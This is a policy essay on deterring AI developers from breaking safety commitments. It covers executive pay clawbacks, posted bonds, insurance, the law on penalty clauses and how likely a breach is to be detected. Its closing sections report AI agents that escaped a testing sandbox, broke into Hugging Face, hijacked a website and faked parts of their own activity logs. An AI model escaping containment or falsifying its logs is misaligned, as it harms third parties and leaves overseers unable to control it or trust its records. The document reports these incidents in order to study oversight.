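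Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. None of the reported conditions on these sales concerned safety. An employee who helped break a commitment in 2024 could have sold $30 million of shares in 2025, before any regulator had opened a case.

### What triggers repayment today

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the twelve months after the false accounts appeared, plus their profits from selling the company's shares in that time.

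Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC can make executives repay money even when the misconduct was not their own. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins, who had run the car-parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the fraud. In the first settlement with an individual under the section, in 2007, William McGuire of the health insurer UnitedHealth gave up roughly $448 million in bonuses, share profits and options. But only the SEC can enforce section 304, and that first settlement came five years after the law passed.

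SEC Rule 10D-1 covers more people. It requires listed companies to have a policy for recovering excess incentive pay from current and former executives when the company restates the figures that determined the pay, as National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains. The rule covers pay from the previous three years and doesn't require misconduct. If an executive received $10 million based on the reported profits but would have received $7 million based on the corrected ones, the company must recover $3 million. The rule exempts salary and shares that vest only because the executive stays at the company.

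Skipping a safety test triggers neither rule, because the accounts remain correct. The SEC could not easily extend Rule 10D-1 to cover skipped tests, because Congress made repayment conditional on "an accounting restatement". Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that the SEC has already gone further than the statute allows.

Most large developers are now subject to both rules. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The main exception is OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but is still private.

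The US Justice Department tried rewarding companies that withhold or recover pay from people responsible for a crime. Its pilot programme covered every corporate case handled by its Criminal Division for three years from 15 March 2023, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). For each dollar a company withheld or recovered, the department cut its fine by a dollar. The company also kept the money, as JD Supra notes, so recovering $1 million was worth $2 million to it. A company that tried in good faith to recover pay but failed could still have its fine cut by up to 25% of the sum it sought.

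Halfway through the pilot, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Report on the Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* counted sixteen companies that had agreed to add compliance criteria to their pay systems, and three that had earned a lower fine. All three had withheld future bonuses rather than recovering any already paid. The amounts were also small. The chemical company Albemarle withheld $763,453 in a case that cost it more than $218 million, and the software company SAP withheld $109,141 in one that cost it over $220 million.

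British banks face the broadest rules. Under the current version, set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), banks must hold back part of the bonuses of people whose decisions can put the bank at risk. They must hold back 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above that for at least four years, which comes to £468,000 on a £1 million bonus. Senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years, plus a retention period of six to twelve months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

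While the bank holds the bonus, it can cancel some or all of it, a power known as malus. The grounds are misconduct, a serious error, a serious failure of risk management or a sharp fall in the bank's performance. The bank can also claw back a bonus already paid on any of these grounds except a fall in performance. Stephenson Harwood puts the clawback period at five years, or seven for senior managers, though A&O Shearman notes that the 2025 reform shortens it for some staff.

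The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to freeze awards to anyone under investigation. Banks must also consider cutting the pay of managers higher up. The regulator refused to define how serious an incident must be before banks cut pay, because it wanted them to be able to respond flexibly.

| Rule | Whose pay | Trigger | Does a skipped safety test count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Restated accounts, caused by misconduct | No |
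| SEC Rule 10D-1 | Current and former executive officers | Restated accounts, whatever the cause | No |
| Justice Department pilot | Wrongdoers, and supervisors who knew | Company resolves a criminal case | Only if it is also a crime |
| UK bank rules | Senior managers and other major risk-takers | Misconduct, serious error or failed risk management | An equivalent failure at a bank could |

### What Wells Fargo took back

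Employees of the US bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure in 2013. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in fines. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people, but the chief executive, John Stumpf, and the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, had kept their pay.

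That changed within weeks, after senators questioned Stumpf in public. The board cancelled $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million of Tolstedt's. In April 2017, after an internal investigation, it cancelled a further $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options and demanded that Stumpf repay $28 million he had received a year earlier. With smaller cuts for other executives, the total passed $180 million, close to the amount of the original fines.

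Only the $28 million, about a fifth of what the two executives lost, had already been paid out. The bank still controlled the rest and could withhold it. Both executives also kept their bonuses from most of the years of misconduct, which prosecutors later dated back to 2002. A bank regulator banned Stumpf from the industry in 2020 and fined him $17.5 million, and Tolstedt agreed to pay $17 million in 2023.

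The Wells Fargo case shows that a board can take large sums from its own chief executive. It is weaker evidence that the threat of clawbacks deters misconduct, because the bank already had clawback policies while the fake accounts were being opened. Stumpf and Tolstedt may have thought the board was very unlikely ever to use them.

### Do clawbacks change how managers behave?

Most of the research concerns accounting. In *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (2012), Chan, Chen and colleagues followed US companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Afterwards the companies restated their accounts less often, and auditors charged them less and reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. DeHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) compared adopters with similar companies that had no clawback and also found that the adopters' reporting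 improved.

Companies that adopt clawbacks voluntarily may be making other reforms too, so the clawback may not explain all of the improvement. A fall in restatements is also ambiguous, because an executive who would lose pay over a restatement has a reason to oppose one. Pyzoha (2015) tested this in an experiment in which financial executives responded to an auditor's proposal to restate. Those with more incentive pay at risk resisted more, unless the auditor was strong.

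A second paper by Chan and colleagues, from 2015, has the most worrying findings for AI. After adopting clawbacks, companies did less of the accounting manipulation that can lead to a restatement, but they made up for it by changing real spending, for instance by cutting research to raise the year's profit. Such changes are usually worse for the company than accounting manipulation, and no clawback covered them. A developer's executives could react similarly by running every test listed in the framework and rushing any work it leaves out.

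### A clawback for broken safety commitments

If the chief executive's $10 million depends on a launch date, the board's simplest step, before any clawback, is to stop tying pay to launch dates. One company in the Justice Department's programme did something similar when it removed contract wins from its sales team's bonus formula. But executives will still gain from speed through revenue targets and promotions, so some of their pay has to be at risk.

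The people liable to repay should be those who can stop a release: the chief executive, whoever approved the launch and the officer responsible for the safety policy. The Justice Department's standard for supervisors would add managers who knew of the misconduct or were wilfully blind to it. The engineers who ran the tests should be exempt because investigators will need them as witnesses.

The clawback should apply when the company is found to have trained or released a model contrary to a written commitment then in force, or to have falsely said that it kept one. Like a fine, and for the same reason, it should not require an accident. Openly withdrawing a commitment would avoid the clawback, just as it avoids a fine.

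Four years is a defensible minimum for deferring executives' pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking at banks emerged within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. Lawsuits take longer, so the deferred pay needs to be frozen as soon as an investigation starts.

It is harder to decide whether repayment should depend on the executive being at fault. A fault requirement would give executives a reason not to ask questions, but without one, an executive whose staff lied about a test could lose years of pay. A reasonable compromise is to take back any award that the early release earned, regardless of fault, as Rule 10D-1 does with excess pay. Cancelling further pay would require proof that the executive knew of the breach or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

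Executives, like companies, are deterred only if they stand to lose at least their gain divided by the chance of punishment. With a 25% chance, an executive who gains $10 million must stand to lose $40 million, so further pay must be at risk beyond the $10 million.

| What the executive loses if punished | Expected payoff from skipping the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because only the company pays | $10 million |
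| The $10 million award | $7.5 million |
| The award and $15 million of other pay | $3.75 million |
| The award and $30 million of other pay | zero |
| The award and $30 million of other pay, but the board acts in only half of proven cases | $5 million |

Amodei's reported pay is a rough guide to whether $40 million is realistic. Suppose a chief executive receives $17 million in shares every year and the company holds back 60%, or about $10 million. If a quarter of each award vests every year, as British rules now allow, about $25 million is still held back just after each new award. If nothing vests until the fourth year, $40 million is. Gradual vesting is more comfortable for the executive, but in this example it reduces the deterrent by more than a third.

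### Insurers, boards and rival employers

All this fails if somebody else covers the loss. If an insurance policy reimbursed 90% of the $40 million, the executive's expected payoff from skipping the test would return to $9 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once an insurer carries the risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, describes how insurers can limit it with deductibles, monitoring and refusal to pay after gross negligence. A ban is simpler for clawbacks. Rule 10D-1 forbids companies to indemnify their executives or pay for such insurance, though executives may still buy their own. British banks must go further and make staff promise not to insure or hedge against losing their bonuses.

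A board can also quietly undo a clawback with a generous new award the following year. Even an honest board may hesitate to pursue one, because companies told the Justice Department that suing to recover pay can cost more than it brings in. State wage laws also make clawbacks harder. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally forbids employers to take back wages once paid, which is another reason to rely on unvested awards.

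Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to the company's prospectus, but its independent trust chooses most of the directors. Those directors would be better placed to discipline a founder than a board the founders had chosen. Still, Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running the company indefinitely. The more reliable method is to make repayment compulsory after a finding of breach, and let a regulator sue if the board does nothing.

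Executives will ask for more pay in return for the risk. An innocent executive with a 5% chance of wrongly losing $40 million on each release would need at least $2 million more per release to make up for it. For ten executives, that comes to $20 million per release, or less than three hours of Anthropic's recent revenue. The company can afford this, but a rival without a clawback could spend the money it saves on recruiting. 36氪 reports that Meta and others have offered AI researchers packages above $100 million. A new employer could also replace whatever the executive forfeits by leaving. A company that adopts a strict clawback alone therefore risks losing executives to rivals, and a law that binds all companies avoids this problem.

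### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's vested equity

Companies can also use the power to cancel pay to silence people. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign, putting at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

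Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. The company soon dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. So the threat was enough to discourage criticism from the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work, even though the company says it never carried it out.

A badly written safety clawback could do the same. Management could use it to threaten a troublesome safety researcher, and anyone who had some part in a breach would have a reason to keep quiet. It would help to limit the clawback to senior decision-makers and unvested pay, set a closed list of triggers, and have an outside body decide whether one has been met. People who report a breach promptly should keep their pay. The evidence from companies is thin but mildly encouraging. One firm in the Justice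 Department's programme saw more internal reports after it began to consider compliance and reporting in annual reviews.

### Founders who don't need the salary

A pay analyst quoted by Stanciuc observes that founders can live off the shares they already own. Cancelling a year's awards means little to a person with billions. But a founder with a large stake is the one executive whom a company fine does affect. Someone who owns 2% of the developer would bear $32 million of a $1.6 billion fine. Their expected cost is $8 million, which equals their 2% share of the company's $400 million gain.

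The balance depends on the founder still owning the shares when the fine arrives. Suppose the market price reflects the extra $400 million, and the founder sells half the stake to buyers who don't know about the skipped test. The founder still gains $8 million but now expects to lose only $4 million. Section 304 deals with this in accounting cases by taking profits from share sales as well as bonuses, and a safety clawback should do the same. Alternatively, a rule could require founders to keep a minimum holding for four years after each major release. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether donated shares count.

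Neither approach works on a leader with no stake. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the charity's tax filing put his pay for that year at about $76,000. Of the sanctions in the Wells Fargo case, only the industry ban that the regulator imposed on Stumpf in 2020 would have mattered to someone in that position.

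## Would money posted in advance work better?

With fines, disgorgement and clawbacks, someone has to collect the money after the breach. By then the developer may have spent it, or may be able to delay payment through years of appeals. With a bond, the developer hands over money or a guarantee before it releases the model, and gets it back if it keeps its promise.

### Liability beyond a company's assets

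A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has no financial reason to worry about the excess. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, restates an argument from the 1980s that companies weigh the cost of a precaution against the payments it is likely to save them, and those payments can't exceed what the companies own.

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident and could cut that to 2% by spending $1 million. The precaution prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a firm able to pay for the whole accident would take it. A firm that owns only $10 million would reduce its expected payments by $300,000, so it would skip the precaution.

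The problem is smaller when careful firms pay nothing. If a firm with $30 million must pay for every accident, the precaution saves it an expected $900,000, which is less than the $1 million the precaution costs. If the firm must pay only when it has neglected the precaution, taking it saves the full 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million, so the firm takes it. A penalty for breaking a safety commitment works this way, because a developer that keeps its commitment owes nothing.

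The largest developers can easily pay such a penalty. The $1.6 billion fine needed to remove the profit from skipping the test is about 0.1% of Anthropic's value when it listed. A smaller developer may not be able to pay its fine in full. If it owns $500 million, including the $400 million it gained from the breach, a 25% chance of losing everything costs it $125 million on average. It still expects to gain $275 million from the breach, however large the fine is.

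Catastrophes are different because no developer could pay for the worst ones. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman, 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). Anthropic might cover damage on Katrina's scale by selling shares, but the pandemic's cost is more than ten times the company's value at listing. That value also consists mostly of expected future profits, which a catastrophe it caused would probably destroy.

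Shavell points out that a firm can often afford a charge for creating a risk even when it couldn't afford to pay for the accident. If pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, a firm with $100,000 can pay a $10,000 charge for polluting, but only a tenth of the damages. This is another reason to make a developer forfeit its bond for skipping the test, whether or not an accident follows.

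### How a bond would work

Before the developer in the example releases its model, somebody has to settle how much it posts, who holds the money, what makes the developer lose it, who decides whether that has happened, and when the developer gets it back.

A bond guarantees that the money is available, but it does not by itself reveal a breach. If only one breach in four leads to forfeiture, the bond must still be $1.6 billion.

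An independent custodian, such as a bank, should hold the money in a separate account that the developer's creditors can't reach. The trigger for payment should be something an outsider can check, such as releasing the model without first filing the results of the promised test. A panel independent of both the developer and the regulator could then rule within a month. If it found a breach, the custodian would pay at once and the developer would have to sue to get the money back, so delay would hurt the developer instead of helping it.

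The release date is harder to set. If the custodian returns the money as soon as the developer files its results, an honest developer goes without it for about two months, but one that files false results gets it back just as quickly. Holding the money for five years would give investigators more time but weaken the threat. Honest and dishonest developers would both have to wait, so a dishonest one would risk losing only a repayment five years away. If the account earns 5%, a bond forfeited only at the end would have to be about $2.5 billion, the same as a fine paid five years late. It seems better to return the money early, once an outside auditor has confirmed the test, and to punish false filings with an ordinary fine.

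### What it costs to tie up the money

Honest developers have to post bonds too. If a developer could earn 15% on its capital and the custodian's account pays 5%, a $1.6 billion bond costs it $160 million a year in lost returns. That comes to about $27 million for a two-month test and $800 million over five years, the latter being twice what the developer would have gained by cheating.

Anthropic takes in $160 million in less than a day, but the same cost would be almost a third of yearly revenue for a developer that makes $500 million. A developer that released four models a year and had to leave each bond in place for a year would have $6.4 billion tied up at any time. One standing bond for all its models would be cheaper, but a developer that had already skipped one test could skip the next without putting any more money at risk. The law would have to make the developer forfeit a separate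 sum for each breach and post a new deposit before its next release.

The developer could instead buy a guarantee from a surety company, which promises to pay if the developer doesn't. Unlike an insurer, a surety normally makes its customer pay it back, so the developer still bears the loss. The developer could also place its own shares with the custodian. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, new shares equal to about 0.1% of the company would be enough, and the developer wouldn't have to put up any cash. The shares would probably hold their value if the developer skipped a test and nobody was harmed, but an accident could make them worthless.

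| Form of a $1.6 billion bond | Yearly cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash with a custodian | $160 million | Hard for small developers to raise |
| Surety guarantee, if the fee is 2% | $32 million | The surety may be unable to pay |
| The developer's own shares | Almost nothing | They may lose their value after a disaster |
| The developer's own promise to pay | Nothing | Worthless if the developer fails |

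### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

The last row of the table describes a real policy. US law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, and to provide security in advance to pay for the work if they don't do it. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, put the total value of this security at about $10.2 billion in 2017. The law also lets states accept a self-bond, a company's promise to pay backed only by its own finances.

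Three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. According to Fortune (2016), bankrupt miners accounted for $2.2 billion of the $3.9 billion in self-bonds in June 2016. Peabody Energy had $1.2 billion. Inside Energy (2016) reports that Peabody told the bankruptcy court it would have to stop mining if it had to provide security for the full amount. Regulators in three states settled for a priority claim on $200 million if the company was liquidated.

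The states escaped the worst because the companies survived. The Sightline Institute (2017) found that by March 2017, all the top coal companies in Wyoming's Powder River Basin had given up self-bonds or committed to do so. But regulators had been unable to obtain proper security when they most needed it. GAO found that they struggled to judge companies' financial health and to get replacement bonds from companies that no longer qualified to self-bond. Courthouse News notes that the federal Bureau of Land Management had ended self-bonding for hard-rock mines in 2001 after similar bankruptcies. GAO advised Congress to do the same for coal, and still listed that advice as open as of February 2026.

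A guarantee from another company can fail in the same way. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes Indemnity National, a surety that backs about 70% of the coal reclamation bonds in West Virginia. As stronger insurers left the declining industry, Indemnity's premiums grew from $2.9 million in 2013 to $105 million in 2023. In 2022 it covered 472 mines, but only 49 of them produced more than trivial amounts of coal. When ERP Environmental Fund, a large operator, laid off its workers in 2020, the state chose not to call in ERP's bonds, because doing so would probably have made Indemnity insolvent and left many other mines without cover.

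Macey and colleagues conclude that only a bond for the full cost, held in assets that are easy to sell, is reliable. Regulators may have even more reason to hesitate to penalize an AI developer, because a government that depends on the developer's models won't want to bankrupt it. Forfeiture is less frightening when a custodian already holds the cash, because the developer has been operating without it.

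Companies can also transfer the liability to a poorer company. Chevron and EQT, another large producer, sold ageing wells to Diversified Energy, which had revenue of $1.05 billion in 2023 and would need $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion to plug all its wells. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study of four states in which large companies transferred low-value wells to smaller and less profitable ones. A frontier developer could similarly let a small partner release a risky model. To prevent this, lawmakers could require the same bond for a model regardless of who releases it.

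### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas provides better evidence on whether bonds change behaviour. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which it could buy from an insurer at a price that reflected its finances and safety record. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal, in a month that the regulator assigned and the producer couldn't change. For a year, some producers therefore had bonds while similar ones did not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this staggered introduction to measure the law's effects.

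Many small producers left the industry in the first year of the rule. Figures in Boomhower's *Online Appendix* show that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of established producers closed that year, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller four-fifths of producers cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Many also sold their drilling sites, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

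Pollution fell too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule applied to them and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69%. These last two figures compare Texas before and after the law passed, so they are weaker evidence than the staggered comparison. Boomhower found a smaller fall in blowouts, 51%, when he used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for wider trends. The other Texas drilling rules that changed at the time were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the fall.

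The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large drillers committed about as many violations after they had to post bonds as before. The judgment-proof argument predicts this, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they did. A bond would probably change a thinly funded AI developer's behaviour more than Google's. The main effect on Google would be that it had to pay before disputing a penalty.

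The comparison with wells makes AI bonds look easier to enforce than they are, because an inspector can find an unplugged well, while a developer that skips a safety test leaves much less evidence.

### A deposit against catastrophe

The most direct proposal for AI bonds comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the rival that deploys first expects

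πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the one that waits expects

−(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels when a rival compares going first with coming second. Each rival prefers to go first once V exceeds I / π, no matter how large D is. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of prizes for which rivals race even though the winner expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $10 trillion. The rivals race if the prize exceeds $111 billion. But the first to deploy breaks even only if the prize is at least $1.22 trillion, and the two rivals together break even only if it is at least $2.33 trillion.

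Tan would require the first to deploy to post a deposit, C, in advance. Since only that rival can lose it, the deposit doesn't cancel. The race now starts when V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)C) / π

C must equal 2D to keep the rivals from deploying before it is in their joint interest. The catastrophe would harm both rivals, and competition has led each of them to ignore both losses.

| Deposit | Prize at which the rivals start to deploy |
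|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $100 billion | $122 billion |
| $1 trillion | $222 billion |
| $20 trillion (twice the loss) | $2.33 trillion |

The $20 trillion figure assumes, as Tan's formula does, that the rival loses its deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance in this example. But Tan's text proposes that the rival lose the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. If an uncertified deployment always led to forfeiture, the necessary deposit would be 2(1 − π)D, or $2 trillion, which is still more than Anthropic was worth when it listed.

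The model also assumes that if one rival waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. But a developer that expects its rival to wait has strong reason to fear a catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that in an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which begins before the race is under way, a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. However, a developer that thinks its rival is more reckless will hurry more as the danger grows, because it believes the world is safer if it wins.

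Tan doubts that the full deposit is possible, since nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and calls the results "directional rather than prescriptive". Smaller deposits should still delay deployment somewhat, and should work best against failures that are severe but survivable. Even then, a leader might forfeit its deposit to dominate everyone else, so Tan also suggests sharing the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it to delay the rivals as long as the $20 trillion deposit would.

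Most safety commitments involve much smaller gains than control of the world economy. If a two-month lead is worth $400 million, for example, a large developer could afford to post a bond based on that gain.

### Letting insurers or rivals carry the risk

Insurance can also cover a liability that a developer couldn't pay alone. Whether it makes the developer more careful depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions. Suppose the law makes the same firm with $10 million insure against the whole $100 million accident. A fair premium is $5 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. If the insurer can check, the firm spends $1 million on the precaution to save $3 million on the premium. Otherwise, the premium is the same either way, and the firm saves $1 million by skipping the precaution.

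Firms that could owe more than they own won't buy full cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 buys insurance against a $100,000 liability, and most of the premium pays for $90,000 of losses that the person would never have borne. Making insurance compulsory solves this, but Shavell notes that it may be better to ban the insurance if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are.

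Trout thinks an insurer improves safety overall when its efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout considers this most likely for catastrophes that harm people other than the customers, because the market does little to punish those. For frontier AI, Trout would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single specialised insurer they jointly own, which could fund safety research and inspect its members. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without government intervention, and would not let a developer use an insurance company set up only for itself, which would be close to a self-bond. Critics of relying on insurers to improve safety point to some that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

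The law can require developers to carry accident insurance and also post a bond that they forfeit if they break their safety promises, as long as it forbids them from insuring the bond. The reason for forbidding this is the same as for clawbacks.

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would cover the rest, each in proportion to a measure of its own riskiness, such as its computing power and revenue. If the damage came to $2 trillion and the responsible company could pay $500 billion, a rival with a 20% share of the remaining $1.5 trillion would owe $300 billion. US insurers use similar funds to cover the policies of a failed competitor.

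Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools, and they know more about the technology than regulators do. To stop them from relying on their rivals' money, Friedman suggests that the others should normally pay only after the responsible company has used up its own. But Friedman also worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety advance, or let a less careful company buy its assets.

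A careful developer might pay heavily for a rival's mistake that it could not see or prevent, since developers guard their models closely. Friedman would exempt safety agreements between developers from competition law, which would help if they were willing to share information about their models. The whole industry might still be unable to pay for the worst disasters. And because the liability arises only after a catastrophe, it does not penalize a developer for skipping a test when no harm results.

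### Newcomers and disputed forfeitures

A bond of $1.6 billion for every release would keep most new developers out of the market. Basing the bond on what a company would gain by skipping a test would help some of them, because a company that would gain $4 million would need to post $16 million. It wouldn't help a newcomer that has few sales but expects large gains from a breakthrough. In Texas, the bonds drove out many small producers, including those with the worst environmental records. Nobody has shown that small AI developers are more dangerous than large ones, so losing them could reduce competition without improving safety.

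Disputes over forfeiture are easier to limit in advance than after a release. The bond agreement could name the test, the model version and the filing date, and let the developer ask for a ruling before release if the wording is unclear. OpenAI and its critics had no such procedure when they disagreed about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel should have no financial interest in the outcome, and forfeited money should not go into the regulator's budget.

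### The rule against penalty clauses

A developer could agree to post a bond as part of a contract, such as one with a government that buys its models. But courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties.

American courts generally ask whether the agreed sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss. This is a serious obstacle to penalizing the skipped test, which may cause no measurable loss. Another obstacle is that a bond of four times the developer's gain is openly meant to deter. California is somewhat more lenient in commercial contracts, where the party objecting to the sum must show that it was unreasonable when the contract was made.

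English law now gives more weight to the reason for the clause. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. In a companion case, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces, even though it had lost nothing from the overstay. A government's interest in a safety test is much stronger, but it is uncertain whether that interest would justify £1 billion or more.

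A legislature can avoid the rule by fixing the bond in a statute. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railway company had given Rhode Island a legally required $100,000 bond, backed by a deposit, and promised to finish a line by a set date. The company went bankrupt before finishing the line, and those handling the bankruptcy wanted the money back. The US Supreme Court let the state keep all of it without proving any loss.

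## Who would notice a breach, and could they prove it?

The running example assumes a sanction probability of 25%. Nobody can check that figure against past cases, because no frontier developer has publicly paid a fine for breaking its own safety framework. But the figure is the product of the probabilities of several steps, and there is some evidence about most of those steps.

### Five steps to a penalty

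Someone outside the group that decided to skip the test has to notice the breach and tell an authority, which has to investigate, prove the breach and collect the penalty. The figures below are invented. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones did.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the breach | 50% | 50% |
| They report it | 50% | 25% |
| The authority investigates | 60% | 15% |
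| It proves the breach | 50% | 7.5% |
| It collects the penalty | 90% | 6.75% |

The developer has less than a 7% chance of paying the penalty, even though no single step looks hopeless. This raises the break-even penalty from $1.6 billion to $5.9 billion. For the chance of paying to reach 25%, each step would have to succeed about 76% of the time.

Improving a weak step lowers the break-even penalty most. Raising the chance of a report from 50% to 75% would cut it by a third, to about $4 billion, while perfect collection would cut it by only a tenth. Some measures improve several steps at once. If a duty to keep test records raised the chances of noticing and of proving a breach to 75% each, the break-even penalty would fall to $2.6 billion.

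### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Researchers who study corporate fraud also have to estimate how much of it nobody discovers. *How pervasive is corporate fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a giant accounting firm that failed in 2002 after the US government indicted it. All its clients had to hire new auditors at once. A new auditor wants to expose its predecessor's mistakes before it becomes responsible for them, so frauds at these companies faced much closer scrutiny than frauds elsewhere.

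Suppose auditors then exposed fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and at 3% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the new auditors had found everything, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three. (These percentages only illustrate the method.)

The study also found a rate of roughly one in three. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors detect to 52% for cases in the SEC's accounting enforcement releases. The new auditors must have missed some frauds, so the true detection rates are probably lower. The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, but the results held when the researchers controlled for factors such as industry and region.

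If an authority learned of one breach in three and the last three steps stayed as in the table, the sanction probability would be 9% and the break-even penalty $4.4 billion. One in three may be too high for a skipped safety test. Listed companies have audited accounts and investors who profit from finding errors in them, and safety testing has nothing comparable. But there are only a few frontier developers, and many people watch them.

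### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The best figures on AI incident disclosure come from one side of a lawsuit. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, or at most about a third.

The similarity to the fraud estimate is a coincidence. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily break a safety commitment. The total also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control, and it leaves out any incident that OpenAI never noticed.

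OpenAI did not connect the July break-in to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The victim discovered the first incident and journalists discovered the second, but a skipped safety test usually has no victim to report it.

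A breach can be hard to prove even after somebody notices it. According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A duty to keep records would therefore have to cover where the developer stores them, so that a model under test can't alter them.

### The Astra allegation

Anyone can notice a breach when it is a missing document. OpenAI published its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The framework sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It defines no tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation, and calls OpenAI's approach to it exploratory.

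In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents made prominent.

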